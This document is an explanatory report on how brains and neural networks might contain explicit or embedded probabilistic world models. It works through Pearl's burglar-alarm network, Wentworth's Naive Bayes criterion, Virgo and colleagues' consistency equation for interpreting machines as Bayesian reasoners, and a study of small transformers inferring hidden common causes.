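# Explicit and embedded probabilistic world models in brains and neural networks

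## What it means for a probabilistic model to be explicit or embedded

A probabilistic world model is a description of what some part of the world contains and how its pieces affect one another, with probabilities for whatever is uncertain. It can be used to predict future events and to infer hidden causes from their visible effects. Statisticians and computer scientists write such models down as diagrams with tables of numbers. Animals and artificial neural networks also predict and infer, often very well, but no one can read a diagram or a table directly off a brain or a file of network weights. Neuroscientists, psychologists and AI researchers have not settled whether brains and networks nevertheless contain probabilistic models, and part of the difficulty is saying what would count as containing one.

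One answer comes from John Wentworth, who works with David Lorell on the mathematical theory of agents. Gretta Duleba, who was studying Wentworth's work, described this answer in *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically*, a LessWrong post from June or July 2026. The post explains the answer as Duleba understood it, in Duleba's words.

The claim has four parts, any of which could be false while the others were true. The first is that advanced agents form probabilistic world models. The second is that they do not store these models as graphs and tables, so someone who examined the biochemistry of a brain or the circuits of a neural network would find something that did not look Bayesian at first glance. The third is that agents, because their resources are limited, also use heuristics on top of these models, which are simple rules that give good answers in familiar conditions without the full calculation.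 The fourth is that if researchers could "reverse-compile" the mechanism, or translate it back into Bayesian form, the translation would fit well, and would fit better the more selection pressure the agent had been under and the more resources it had.

Duleba attributes a weaker view to Wentworth for very simple agents. A bacterium such as *E. coli* probably does no causal reasoning, but a biologist can still usefully describe it as if it had goals and beliefs, because evolution has tuned its behaviour to the conditions its ancestors met. The model here is the biologist's, and the claim places a model inside the agent only when the agent is advanced. The argument is that an agent needs a compact causal model of its environment, with concepts as components, to predict and steer events well. Duleba does not prove this, although theorems support similar conclusions for agents that can pursue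 a wide enough range of goals.

As stated, the claim is hard to test for two reasons. First, Duleba describes the fit between mechanism and model as a good approximation in one place and as an isomorphism, a much stronger exact correspondence of structure, in another. Second, the claim allows for heuristics, so when an agent departs from Bayes' rule, a defender can attribute the departure to a heuristic and maintain that the model is still there underneath, unless there is some independent way to distinguish the heuristic from the model. Duleba looked for rival frameworks and found no serious one except hard-wired control for the simplest agents. A commenter on the post suggested infra-Bayesianism, which uses sets of probability distributions instead of a single one.

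Wentworth has a practical use for the translation. The research programme outlined in *The Plan* is to understand agency and abstraction well enough to read an AI's internal concepts, and then to look among those concepts for a good target for the AI to aim at. In *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026), Duleba similarly wants to find out what an AI is thinking about at a given time. Nobody can yet do this in general. In the AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), Wentworth said there was no good way to get from a low-level mechanism to a statement about how the system models the world.

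### The alarm network

A textbook example that goes back to the computer scientist Judea Pearl shows what a model looks like when it is written down. A house in a place with earthquakes has a burglar alarm. The model has three true-or-false variables, burglary, earthquake and alarm, with arrows from burglary and earthquake to alarm. Over some fixed period, a burglary has probability 0.001 and an earthquake 0.002. The alarm sounds with probability 0.95 if both occur, 0.94 if only a burglary occurs, 0.29 if only an earthquake occurs, and 0.001 if neither occurs.

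A Bayesian network is a directed graph whose nodes are variables and whose arrows never form a cycle. Each node has a table that gives the variable's probabilities for each combination of its parents' values. A node's parents are the nodes with arrows pointing to it. The network is causal if the arrows also show what an intervention would change.

Suppose that the alarm sounds. Four situations could lie behind it, and the product of the two middle columns gives the weight of each.

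| Burglary | Earthquake | Probability of the combination | Probability of an alarm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.000002 | 0.95 | 0.0000019 |
| yes | no | 0.000998 | 0.94 | 0.0009381 |
| no | yes | 0.001998 | 0.29 | 0.0005794 |
| no | no | 0.997002 | 0.001 | 0.0009970 |

The products add up to 0.002516, the overall probability of an alarm. The two rows with a burglary make up 0.000940 of that, so the probability of a burglary given the alarm is 0.374. If the radio then reports an earthquake, only the two rows with an earthquake remain, and the probability of a burglary falls to 0.0000019 out of 0.0005813, or 0.003. This drop is called explaining away, because the earthquake accounts for the alarm and leaves little reason to suspect a burglary. The two causes become linked only once their common effect is known, so without knowing whether the alarm had sounded, news of an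 earthquake would not change the probability of a burglary.

Three terms describe the parts of such a calculation. The prior is the probability of a hypothesis before the data, here 0.001 for a burglary. The likelihood is the probability of the data under the hypothesis: an alarm has probability 0.940 given a burglary and 0.00158 given none. The posterior is the probability of the hypothesis after the data, here 0.374. Bayes' rule gets from the first two to the third, and it takes its simplest form in log odds, the logarithm of the probability for a hypothesis divided by the probability against it:

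log posterior odds = log prior odds + log (likelihood if true ÷ likelihood if false)

The natural log odds of a burglary start at −6.91. The alarm adds 6.39, giving −0.52, or a probability of 0.374. Independent pieces of evidence add up on this scale. For example, a window sensor that is connected with the alarm only through burglary, and is four times as likely to trip with a burglar as without one, would add 1.39 and bring the probability to about 0.70. The earthquake report is not evidence for or against a burglary on its own, but it reduces the amount the alarm adds from 6.39 to 1.19, because an alarm is much less surprising during an earthquake.

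### What separate storage allows

The alarm network is an explicit model because its three variables, two arrows and six probabilities are separate items that a person or a program can read and edit one by one.

If burglaries become ten times as common, only one of the six probabilities has to change, from 0.001 to 0.01. The other five, which describe earthquakes and how the alarm works, stay the same. The probability of a burglary given the alarm is then 0.857, or 0.032 if there is also an earthquake.

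We can also use the tables to answer questions they weren't designed for. For example, the probability of an earthquake given an alarm is 0.231, and the probability that the alarm stays silent given a burglary is 0.060. Cognitive scientists care about this flexibility because people have it too. *Concepts in a Probabilistic Language of Thought*, a 2015 chapter, addresses the problem of finding mental representations that are abstract enough to extend to new situations and questions but concrete enough to make detailed quantitative predictions.

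Because the network is causal, it can also represent interventions. When a technician presses the test button, the alarm sounds for a reason unrelated to burglars or earthquakes. In the graph, this means deleting both arrows into the alarm and setting the alarm to true. The probability of a burglary remains 0.001, but someone who heard the alarm without knowing about the technician should put it at 0.374.

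### The same answers without the tables

A function can return the same posteriors and contain none of these items. Take one that deals only with occasions when the alarm is sounding. Its input *q* is 1 if there is a report of an earthquake and 0 if there is no news either way, and its output is the log odds of a burglary:

log odds = −0.517 − 5.203 *q*

Training on enough past alarms could produce these two numbers without anyone drawing a graph. The function gives 0.374 for *q* = 0 and 0.003 for *q* = 1, as the network does. Neither number is an entry in the tables, and nothing in the formula corresponds to an arrow. This is a small example of an embedded model, one that a mechanism implements without storing its variables, arrows and probabilities as separate items.

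The function covers much less than the network. It gives no probability for an earthquake. It returns 0.374 when the technician presses the button, because the formula doesn't distinguish hearing an alarm from causing one. Even in this function, the burglary prior can be changed separately. If burglaries become ten times as common, adding 2.312 to the first number corrects both answers. But if earthquakes become ten times as common, both numbers have to change, the first to −1.975 and the second to −3.746, because the earthquake prior is spread over the whole formula and mixed with everything else that went into it.

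Another problem with working backwards from the function to the tables is that different tables fit equally well. Imagine a second town where burglaries have probability 0.01 and the alarm sounds with probability 0.0941 for a burglary during an earthquake and 0.0932 for a burglary alone. With the other entries unchanged, the posteriors are again 0.374 and 0.003. The function is therefore correct for both towns, even though the alarm misses about 6 per cent of burglaries in the first and about 91 per cent in the second. A model is identifiable when no other model fits the available data equally well. The alarm network is not identifiable from the function's answers alone, so translating the function back into Bayesian form would require other evidence to choose between the two towns.

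### Why a graph is smaller than a list of worlds

In *How We Picture Bayesian Agents*, Wentworth and Lorell accept that a Bayesian agent behaves as if it listed every possible state of the world, gave each a probability, and revised the entire list after every observation, but they expect its internals to be quite different. Much of the resistance to Bayesian accounts of the mind comes from picturing an agent that literally does this.

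The list gets long quickly. Thirty yes-or-no variables have 2³⁰ joint states, more than a billion. In a Bayesian network where no variable has more than three parents, each variable's table needs at most eight probabilities, so thirty variables need at most 240. With sixty variables, the network needs at most 480 probabilities, while the list has more than a billion billion states. Wentworth and Lorell make the general point that storage grows linearly with the size of the world for a sparse graph (one with few arrows per variable) and exponentially for the full list.

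The Markov condition justifies this saving. It says that once the values of a variable's direct causes are known, only the variable's direct and indirect effects can give further information about it. Suppose the alarm network also includes a neighbour who telephones on hearing the alarm. Once we know that the alarm sounded, learning whether a burglar or an earthquake set it off doesn't change the probability of a call. The neighbour's table therefore needs a column for the alarm but not for burglary or earthquakes. If the neighbour also called on feeling the ground shake, the condition would fail for this graph, and the model would need an arrow from the earthquake to the call.

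Even a sparse graph of the whole world would not fit inside an agent that is a small part of that world. Wentworth and Lorell therefore imagine the agent's model as something like a computer program, built from small, reusable submodels that call one another. A few lines of such a program can describe an infinite causal graph, provided the graph's structure repeats. New observations spread through the model as messages between neighbouring variables, and their effects usually die out quickly. For example, seeing a bird fly past the office does not change beliefs about the price of petrol. Wentworth and Lorell say that the exact procedure for large models is an open problem. Their post is conceptual and reports no measurements of a brain or a neural network.

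The picture does make the talk of heuristics more specific. An agent can save work by storing the results of long calculations and reusing them, which computer scientists call caching. If the agent then learns something new and does not update every stored result, its beliefs will contradict one another, and it will behave in un-Bayesian ways even though its underlying model is sound. In the comments, the writer Gwern Branwen preferred the word "amortized" to "cached". On that view, learning gradually compiles a slow, flexible Bayesian calculation into a fast routine for particular cases, much as a software compiler turns readable source code into a program that runs quickly but is hard to alter. The function with two numbers is such a routine. This view leaves open whether a trained system retains anything like the source code, and a system could consist entirely of compiled routines.

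Wentworth and Lorell also expect most variables in an agent's model to be latent. A latent variable is a quantity that a model infers rather than observes directly, such as the bias of a die or the common ancestry of two species. Here too, different models can produce the same behaviour. One person may treat a series of die rolls as the product of an unknown bias, and another may treat them as having complicated correlations and no bias behind them, yet their predictions will be identical. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell consider two agents who agree about the observations but may explain them with completely different latent variables. They look for mathematical conditions under which those variables would have to correspond. By the 2025 update of *The Plan*, they regarded this work as a major foothold and the next step as still very much unsolved.

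### Looking inside a network or a brain

An artificial neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. The numbers that the units produce are called activations, and they change with the input. In a transformer, the kind of network behind today's large language models, the input is a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words or other symbols). Each position in the sequence has its own list of activations, called the residual stream, and each layer reads from this list and adds its output back to it. The residual stream is therefore the natural place to look for any running estimate that a transformer might keep.

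A probe is a simple function, usually linear, that a researcher fits to read a quantity out of a network's activations. For the alarm example, the researcher would run the network on many different reports, record the activations each time, and calculate the correct posterior from the tables. The researcher would then find the weighted sum of activations that comes closest to that posterior, and test it on reports not used in the fitting. If the probe succeeds, the posterior is easy to read from the activations, but the network may not use it. The probe may even be computing the posterior itself, since activations that merely copy the alarm and earthquake reports already contain all the information needed to calculate it.

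An intervention is a deliberate change to an internal state or a variable, made to see its effect. Here the researcher would shift the activations until the probe read 0.9 instead of 0.374, run the remaining layers, and check whether the network's output changed to match. If the output does not change, the probe has found a quantity that the network does not use.

Neuroscientists have counterparts to each of these. They record how often neurons fire instead of activations, using fine electrodes or a microscope and a dye or protein that lights up in active cells. They fit the same sort of function to the recordings and usually call it a decoder. To intervene, they stimulate cells with an electric current, or genetically modify them so that light can switch them on and off. The evidence is poorer than in an artificial network, where researchers can inspect every activation and repeat any input,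 because an experimenter records only a small fraction of the neurons in a brain and can never run exactly the same trial twice.

### Three tests

Neither Duleba nor Wentworth gives a procedure for deciding whether a particular system contains an embedded model, so this report applies three increasingly difficult tests to the cases below.

A system shows a behavioural match if its outputs agree with those of a Bayesian model stated beforehand. The model must be stated first because a researcher who can choose the prior and likelihoods after seeing the behaviour can fit almost anything. The two-number function matches the behaviour of the alarm network on the occasions it covers. A printed card with the answers 0.374 and 0.003 would too, so agreement in behaviour can support Duleba's claim but not settle it.

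State match requires that a system's internal states map to the model's posteriors and change according to Bayes' rule when evidence arrives. A system that receives the alarm first and the earthquake report a minute later should enter a state that maps to a posterior of 0.374, then move to one that maps to 0.003. Researchers usually test this with probes. A formal definition of an embedded model has to restrict the mapping from states to probabilities, because with enough freedom in the mapping, a researcher could find posteriors in nearly any physical system.

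The hardest test is whether the model's parts are separable, so that an experimenter can locate and change the prior, the likelihoods or the arrows without disturbing the others. Explicit models pass by construction. An embedded model doesn't store these parts as separate items, but it might still pass. For example, a prior could be spread over thousands of units yet correspond to one pattern of activity that an experimenter can turn up or down without changing the rest of the model. Duleba's post suggests this kind of test. Duleba argues that capable agents have causal models with concepts as components, and also warns that overlapping concepts in a neural network are hard to separate. In the two-number function, the burglary prior passes, the earthquake prior fails, and there are no arrows to find.

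## An earthquake score and a counting machine: when a mechanism amounts to a Bayesian model

Wentworth gives an example of someone who uses a Bayesian model without knowing it. A seismologist with no training in statistics has earthquake sensors spread over an area, some more reliable than others. The seismologist intuitively gives each sensor one score for firing and another for staying silent, then adds up the scores to judge whether there is an earthquake.

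This procedure is equivalent to a Naive Bayes model, which is a Bayesian network with one hidden variable and an arrow from it to each observation. There are no arrows between the observations, so once we know whether there is an earthquake, an error by one sensor does not change the probability of an error by another. Because of this independence, the posterior log odds of an earthquake are the prior log odds plus one term for each sensor, which is the same form as the seismologist's total.

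### What the scores decode to

Wentworth extends the idea to any mechanism that turns inputs x₁, x₂, …, xₙ into an output f(x). The mechanism embeds a Naive Bayes model if the following equation holds for every combination of inputs:

G(f(x)) = c + g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + gₙ(xₙ)

We know f and have to find G, c and the gᵢ. The function G converts the mechanism's output into posterior log odds, and the constant c is the prior log odds. Each term gᵢ(xᵢ) is the evidence from one input, which is the logarithm of the ratio of that input's probability during an earthquake to its probability at other times. For the seismologist, we can solve the equation by letting G leave the total unchanged, setting c to zero and using the scores as the gᵢ.

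Take a sensor that scores +2 when it fires and −1 when it is silent. If it fires with probability *p* during an earthquake and *q* in a quiet period, the scores require that

ln (*p* ÷ *q*) = 2 and ln ((1 − *p*) ÷ (1 − *q*)) = −1

The only solution is *p* = 0.665 and *q* = 0.090. With even prior odds, the seismologist is treating the sensor as if it fires in 66.5 per cent of earthquakes and 9.0 per cent of quiet periods. If two out of three such sensors fire, the total is 2 + 2 − 1 = 3, which corresponds to an earthquake probability of 0.95. The procedure embeds this model even if the seismologist's intuitions are poor and the model is wrong about the sensors.

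Other models fit the same scores. Suppose there is only one sensor and the prior log odds are +0.5, a probability of 0.62. A symmetric sensor that is right 81.8 per cent of the time adds 1.5 when it fires and subtracts 1.5 when it is silent, so the posterior log odds are again 2 and −1. Any prior between 0.27 and 0.88 gives the same scores with a suitable sensor. As with the two towns in the alarm example, outside evidence could distinguish between the models. The sensor should fire 37.8 per cent of the time under the model with even prior odds and 57.8 per cent of the time under the other, but the scores don't record how often it fires.

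The interpretation is even less constrained if nobody has specified that the scores are log odds. If G doubles the total, for example, the same sensor provides evidence of +4 or −2, and with even prior odds it fires in 86.7 per cent of earthquakes and 1.6 per cent of quiet periods.

The scores also pass the test of separable parts only in a limited sense. The seismologist can change one sensor's scores without affecting the other sensors' scores. But each score depends on both of that sensor's probabilities, so with even prior odds, raising one score from +2 to +3 changes both probabilities, to 64.4 and 3.2 per cent.

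### A mechanism that fails, and a solution that always works

Some mechanisms do not embed a Naive Bayes model. One example is an exclusive-or circuit, which outputs 1 if exactly one of two sensors fires and 0 otherwise. If we write 1 for a sensor that fires and 0 for a silent one, the equation imposes four conditions.

| Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Output | What the equation requires |
|---|---|---|---|
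| silent | silent | 0 | G(0) = c + g₁(0) + g₂(0) |
| fires | fires | 0 | G(0) = c + g₁(1) + g₂(1) |
| fires | silent | 1 | G(1) = c + g₁(1) + g₂(0) |
| silent | fires | 1 | G(1) = c + g₁(0) + g₂(1) |

The right-hand sides of the two rows with output 0 have the same sum as those of the two rows with output 1, so G(0) must equal G(1). All four right-hand sides are therefore equal, so g₁(0) = g₁(1) and g₂(0) = g₂(1). This means each sensor provides the same evidence whether it fires or stays silent. The probabilities of firing and silence add up to one whether or not there is an earthquake, so that evidence must be zero. The posterior therefore always equals the prior, and the sensors provide no information about earthquakes.

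A reader of Wentworth's post pointed out that constants of this kind solve the equation for any f. Wentworth agreed that the definition needed another assumption to exclude them, but was not yet sure which one was right. The simplest option, from the mathematician János Aczél, is to require the functions to be monotonic (always rising or always falling), but Wentworth thought people usually chose this for mathematical convenience. A natural minimum requirement is that at least one input can change the posterior, which is not true of the exclusive-or circuit.

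However, the circuit fails only as a Naive Bayes model. Suppose the two sensors disagree in 90 per cent of earthquakes and 10 per cent of quiet periods. The circuit's output then contains all the information the sensors provide about whether there is an earthquake, and with even prior odds it corresponds to a probability of 0.9 or 0.1. The model for this case needs an arrow between the sensors. If we allowed every possible graph, every function would embed some Bayesian model, because we could choose the joint probabilities of the inputs to produce any posteriors. Saying that a mechanism embeds a Bayesian model therefore means little unless we specify which graphs are allowed.

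Another reader doubted that "embedded" was the right word, because the equation relates inputs to outputs and ignores what happens in between. In that respect it tests for a behavioural match. Wentworth replied that one could pick out any piece of a large computation and ask whether it contained the model. The equation still treats all the evidence as arriving at once, whereas an animal or a robot receives it a little at a time and has to carry its conclusions forward in some internal state.

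### The consistency equation

In *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021) worked out when such internal states can count as beliefs. They start with a machine that has a set of possible states, a set of possible inputs, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and input. An interpretation map ψ assigns a probability distribution to each state, so that ψ(*h* | *y*) is the belief in hypothesis *h* that an observer attributes to the machine in state *y*. The observer also attributes a model φ to the machine, where φ(*s* | *h*) is the probability of input *s* under hypothesis *h*.

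The interpretation is consistent if the following equation holds for every hypothesis whenever input *s* can take the machine from state *y* to state *y′*:

ψ(*h* | *y*) × φ(*s* | *h*) = P(*s* | *y*) × ψ(*h* | *y′*)

Here P(*s* | *y*) is the probability of the input according to the beliefs in state *y*, which is the sum of the left-hand side over all hypotheses. In words, the prior times the likelihood equals the probability of the input times the posterior. Dividing both sides by P(*s* | *y*) gives Bayes' rule, with the machine's new state supplying the posterior. If P(*s* | *y*) is zero, the input is impossible according to the beliefs attributed to the machine, and any posterior satisfies the equation.

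This version is for a hypothesis that stays true or false throughout. A more general version covers hidden states that change between inputs, such as the position of a moving object. Inferring such states is called filtering. Engineers build machines to do this, such as the Kalman filter, which tracks a quantity by storing the parameters of a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and updating them after each measurement. *Unifilar Machines and the Adjoint Structure of Bayesian Filtering* (Virgo, 2023) develops the general mathematics of filters that store parameters this way.

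### A machine that stores a difference

Virgo and colleagues give the example of a machine whose inputs are each +1 or −1 and whose state is their running total, *k*. Five inputs of +1 and three of −1 leave it in the same state, *k* = 2, as two inputs of +1 alone.

To interpret this as Bayesian inference, suppose that the inputs come from one of two sources. The plus source produces +1 with probability 0.75 and −1 with probability 0.25, while the minus source does the reverse. If the odds are even at *k* = 0, each +1 multiplies the odds on the plus source by 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3, and each −1 divides them by 3. The odds in state *k* are therefore 3ᵏ, and the probability of the plus source is

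3ᵏ ÷ (1 + 3ᵏ)

(The formula printed in the paper mistakenly makes the probabilities of the two sources add up to a half.) At *k* = 2 the probability is 0.9. If the next input is +1, Bayes' rule gives 0.675 ÷ 0.7 = 0.964, exactly the formula's value for *k* = 3. The equation also holds for all other states and inputs, so the machine passes the test for a state match.

But this interpretation isn't unique. The sources could equally well produce their favoured input with probability 0.9, and then each input would change the odds by a factor of 9. The prior isn't fixed either, as the last column of the table shows.

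| State *k* | Sources 0.75 and 0.25, even prior | Sources 0.9 and 0.1, even prior | Sources 0.75 and 0.25, prior 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.988 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.964 | 0.999 | 0.75 |

All three columns satisfy the consistency equation, and they describe the same mechanism. The machine only adds and subtracts 1. The figure of 0.75 appears only in the observer's map and model, so the machine has no stored likelihood that an experimenter could find and change. Seeing the machine act on its state would not necessarily help. If it sounds an alarm at *k* = 2, the threshold could be 90 per cent certainty or 98.8 per cent, because the same action fits different combinations of beliefs and preferences.

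The mechanism does rule out many interpretations. An input of +1 followed by −1 returns the machine to its original state, so the two inputs must cancel exactly as evidence. Suppose one source produced +1 with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.4. An input of +1 would double the odds on the first source and an input of −1 would divide them by 3, so the pair should multiply the odds by two-thirds. The machine's state cannot reflect that change. Two different sources allow exact cancellation only if one produces +1 with the same probability that the other produces −1, so the machine cannot be consistently interpreted as estimating the bias of a coin that could have any bias.

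### A machine that keeps both counts

Virgo and colleagues also describe a machine that counts the two kinds of input separately. Its state is a pair of numbers (*i*, *j*). An input of +1 increases *i* by one, and an input of −1 increases *j* by one. Let the machine start at (1, 1).

This machine can estimate the bias of a coin. Let *h* be the unknown probability of +1, which can be anything from 0 to 1. The interpretation map assigns state (*i*, *j*) a Beta distribution with density proportional to *h*^(*i* − 1) × (1 − *h*)^(*j* − 1). At (1, 1), every bias is equally likely. An input of +1 has likelihood *h*, so Bayes' rule multiplies the density by *h*, and adding one to *i* does the same. The probability that the next input will be +1 is *i* ÷ (*i* + *j*).

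We can also interpret the same machine as choosing between a plus source and a minus source, because *i* − *j* can serve as *k*. The two interpretations sometimes differ widely. After 300 inputs of +1 and 298 of −1, the machine is in state (301, 299). If we interpret it as estimating a coin's bias, the estimate is 0.50, give or take about 0.02, and the probability that the next input is +1 is 0.50. If we interpret it as choosing between two sources, the plus source has a probability of 0.90, and the probability that the next input is +1 is 0.70.

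According to Virgo and colleagues, the machine's own dynamics cannot show which interpretation is correct, but they leave open that a wider context might, such as a designer's intentions or the effects of natural selection. If the machine is part of a larger system, an experimenter could also add ten to both counts and watch the system's behaviour. The belief about the two sources would not change, but the estimate of the coin's bias would move towards one half unless the counts were equal. A change in behaviour would therefore count against the two-source interpretation.

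### Beliefs that are consistent but wrong

The consistency equation refers only to the machine and the model that an observer attributes to it, not to the real environment. If the machine that stores a running total received its inputs from a fair coin, its beliefs would still change exactly as Bayes' rule requires, and it would occasionally become almost certain of a source that did not exist. Virgo and colleagues see leaving out the real environment as an advantage, because a system that reasons correctly in one environment may end up in another.

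Isomura (2026), in *Information mechanics*, similarly argues that Bayesian updating guarantees internal coherence but not an accurate picture of the world, since the same observations can support many latent explanations. Isomura also derives limits on internal states. A state can never be more informative about a hidden cause than the observations are, and it is nearly as informative if it preserves nearly everything in them. So showing that the states of a brain or network match a model doesn't show that the model matches the environment.

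### Noise and limited memory

Occasional mistakes can make the equation hard to satisfy. Suppose that when the running-total machine receives +1, it moves from *k* to *k* + 1 with probability 0.999 and stays at *k* with probability 0.001. Bayes' rule allows only one posterior for a given prior and input, so *k* and *k* + 1 must both map to that posterior. The same argument applies to every neighboring pair of states, so all states must map to the same belief. This leaves only trivial interpretations, in which the belief never changes.

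Virgo and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for machines with a finite number of states. If every input can take the machine from any state to any other, all the states must carry the same belief, because each is a possible result of the same prior and input. A transition imposes the same condition whether it happens half the time or once in a billion times.

A machine can behave randomly in some ways and still have a consistent Bayesian interpretation. It can move at random among states that map to the same belief, and it can behave randomly after an input that the attributed model rules out. Virgo and colleagues give an example with three states, one for complete uncertainty between two hypotheses and one for certainty about each. The inputs reveal which hypothesis is true, so the machine moves from uncertainty to the matching certainty and stays there. If a later input contradicts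 that certainty, the machine can jump at random and the interpretation is still consistent.

Limited memory causes similar problems even without noise. Suppose the running total cannot go above 5 or below −5. At *k* = 5, another +1 leaves the state unchanged, although under Bayes' rule the belief should grow stronger. If the sources are less than perfectly reliable, only complete certainty stays the same when more evidence arrives. But if *k* = 5 means complete certainty, then so does *k* = 4, because an input of −1 moves the machine from 5 to 4 and cannot reduce complete certainty. The same reasoning applies to every lower state. The machine therefore has no non-trivial interpretation of this kind, even though it handles its first five inputs perfectly.

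Neurons' responses to the same stimulus vary from one presentation to the next. If this noise could take a brain from any state to any other, no non-trivial interpretation would satisfy the equation exactly. The brain could still track probabilities, just as a machine that misses one input in a thousand is still very good at identifying the source. But a state match in a brain will probably be approximate, so researchers need to say in advance how much error they will accept. Otherwise they could use noise, like heuristics, to excuse any mismatch. The 2021 paper offers no equation for approximate inference, although it suggests that one exists. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, also require exact updating and do not cover approximations.

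The free energy principle, associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, deals with approximate inference from the start. It considers a system whose internal states are statistically separated from the outside world by a boundary called a Markov blanket. It treats those states as parameters of a belief about the outside world, and interprets their changes as reducing variational free energy, which is lowest when the belief equals the Bayesian posterior. Virgo and colleagues found something like an interpretation map in this literature, but did not know whether it satisfied any consistency equation. That map depends on the long-run statistics of the system in its real environment, whereas their own approach allows the attributed model to be wrong about the world. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) write in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* that work on the principle tends to look for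 a single privileged belief state. But according to *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026), the step from internal states to beliefs is "not forced by the dynamics", and more than one map is possible.

### Machines that act

The machines described so far only receive inputs. Biehl and Virgo extend the definition to machines that also act, using partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs). In these decision problems, an agent cannot see the state of the world directly, its actions affect that state, and its rewards depend on both the state and the action. An observer can interpret a machine as solving a POMDP if it meets two conditions. Its states must map to beliefs that change according to Bayes' rule, and in each state it must take the best action given those beliefs.

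Biehl and Virgo built an example machine from a published solution to a problem with two hidden states. The machine stores one number between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the probability of the first hidden state, and it switches from one action to the other at 0.1188. When the number is 0.5, one sensor value changes it to 0.648 and the other to 0.12, as Bayes' rule requires. The rewards are part of the interpretation, and the machine never observes them.

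Requiring sensible actions narrows the choice of interpretations but still allows trivial ones. McGregor and colleagues consider behaviour alone and prove that every system has at least one interpretation in terms of goals and beliefs, although it may be trivial. An observer can say of any system without randomness that it believes any other behaviour would ruin its chances of success. They doubt that such an explanation would often be useful, and suspect that the limits on real agents' memory and computing power could help to identify better ones. But those limits also create difficulties. In the absent-minded driver puzzle, a driver must choose whether to turn off or carry on at junctions that look identical, and cannot remember how many have gone by. The best policy is partly random, and it has no interpretation in which beliefs and goals update as the theory prescribes for agents without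 such limits.

Control engineers have their own notion of an internal model. For instance, a controller that cancels a regular vibration may have to generate a matching vibration itself. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) shows that such models are a special case of the filtering described above. Each state of the controller corresponds to a very limited kind of belief, a set of states that the world might be in, with no probabilities attached. The set changes as the world changes, but it does not depend on what the controller observes, because the theory assumes that the controller stops responding to its inputs once it has reached its target.

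*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) uses sets of possibilities to prove that every successful regulator can be interpreted as having a model of its environment. The proof starts with a collection of combined agent and environment states that all count as success and that the pair never leaves once inside. For each agent state, the observer attributes to the agent the belief that the environment is in one of the states paired with that agent state in the collection. Since the pair never leaves the collection, the new belief after each step includes every possibility that the old belief and the new input allow. It may also include others, which amounts to forgetting. This condition is more lenient than the exact updating in the earlier definitions, but it gives no limit on how far a probability may differ from the correct posterior.

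The theorem applies even to a doorstop. A doorstop has only one state, so the belief attributed to it is always that the door is in one of the positions from which it will stay open. Virgo and colleagues contrast this with a detective whose internal state changes with each discovery as she rules out suspects. Because the theorem covers both cases, it cannot show that an advanced agent has the kind of world model that Duleba describes. Showing this would require an interpretation in which the beliefs depend on the agent's state and respond to evidence, and Virgo and colleagues do not yet have a way to measure how far the beliefs in a given interpretation do this.

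## Small transformers that infer a hidden common cause

A neural network that has learned to infer a hidden cause should have internal states that respond to evidence. In *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) trained 45 transformers on such a task and worked out how they arrive at their answers. Each network has only 4,051 parameters and can be compared with the task's exact Bayesian solution.

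### The task

The training data are sequences of symbols in groups of three, with a marker between groups. Each group comes from a small Bayesian network with one cause and two effects. All three variables are either plus or minus. The cause is plus half the time, and each effect matches the cause with a fixed probability, regardless of the other effect's value. The graph has the same form as the seismologist's model.

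This model has three versions, called contexts, in which the probability that an effect agrees with the cause is 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Each context has its own six symbols, one for each value of each variable. The three symbols in a group appear in random order, so their positions don't show which one is the cause. The cause is hidden only until its symbol appears, which in a third of the groups is after both effects.

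The network has to predict each symbol from the ones before it. In the 0.8 context, one plus effect makes the odds on a plus cause 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or 4 to 1. A second plus effect multiplies the odds by 4 again, to 16 to 1. In log odds, each effect adds or subtracts 1.386.

| Effects so far | Log odds of a plus cause | Probability of a plus cause |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 50% |
| one plus | 1.386 | 80% |
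| two plus | 2.773 | 94.1% |
| one plus, one minus | 0 | 50% |

After two plus effects, the probability that the cause is plus is 84.5 per cent in the 0.7 context and 98.8 per cent in the 0.9 context. One effect also helps predict the other, because both probably match the cause. In the 0.8 context, if the first effect is plus, the second is plus with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

Mohammadpour and Franke withheld part of one context from each network. Whenever both effects in that context came before the cause, they left the cause out of the training signal and stopped the network from reading it later. Training therefore covered what one effect implies in every context, but covered what two effects imply only in the other contexts. They trained 15 networks for each choice of context, with different random starting weights. Earlier studies, such as *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer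 Attention* (2025), had already reported small transformers that compute Bayesian posteriors, but according to Mohammadpour and Franke, those studies tested cases that were also in the training data.

The networks' predictions were accurate on familiar cases. In the withheld cases, the error was about ten times the overall average, though still far below that of a random baseline. The predictions were also consistent with the independences in the graph. Reversing the order of two symbols made no difference beyond the usual error, and neither did changing the value of one effect once the cause had appeared, as the Markov condition requires. Changing the value of the cause moved an average of 0.56 of the probability from one value of the remaining effect to the other, close to the correct 0.60. These results are for the most Bayesian version of each network, since Mohammadpour and Franke kept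 the one whose predictions on fresh sequences came closest to the exact posteriors.

### From symbols to a posterior

A transformer first turns each symbol into an embedding, a list of numbers (16 here) that training adjusts. Mohammadpour and Franke split each embedding into a part that depends on the symbol's variable, a part that depends on its value (plus or minus), and a remainder for particular combinations of the two. The variable part is the largest. The value part points in much the same direction for the cause and both effects. An effect's plus and minus embeddings are further apart in contexts where the effects are more reliable.

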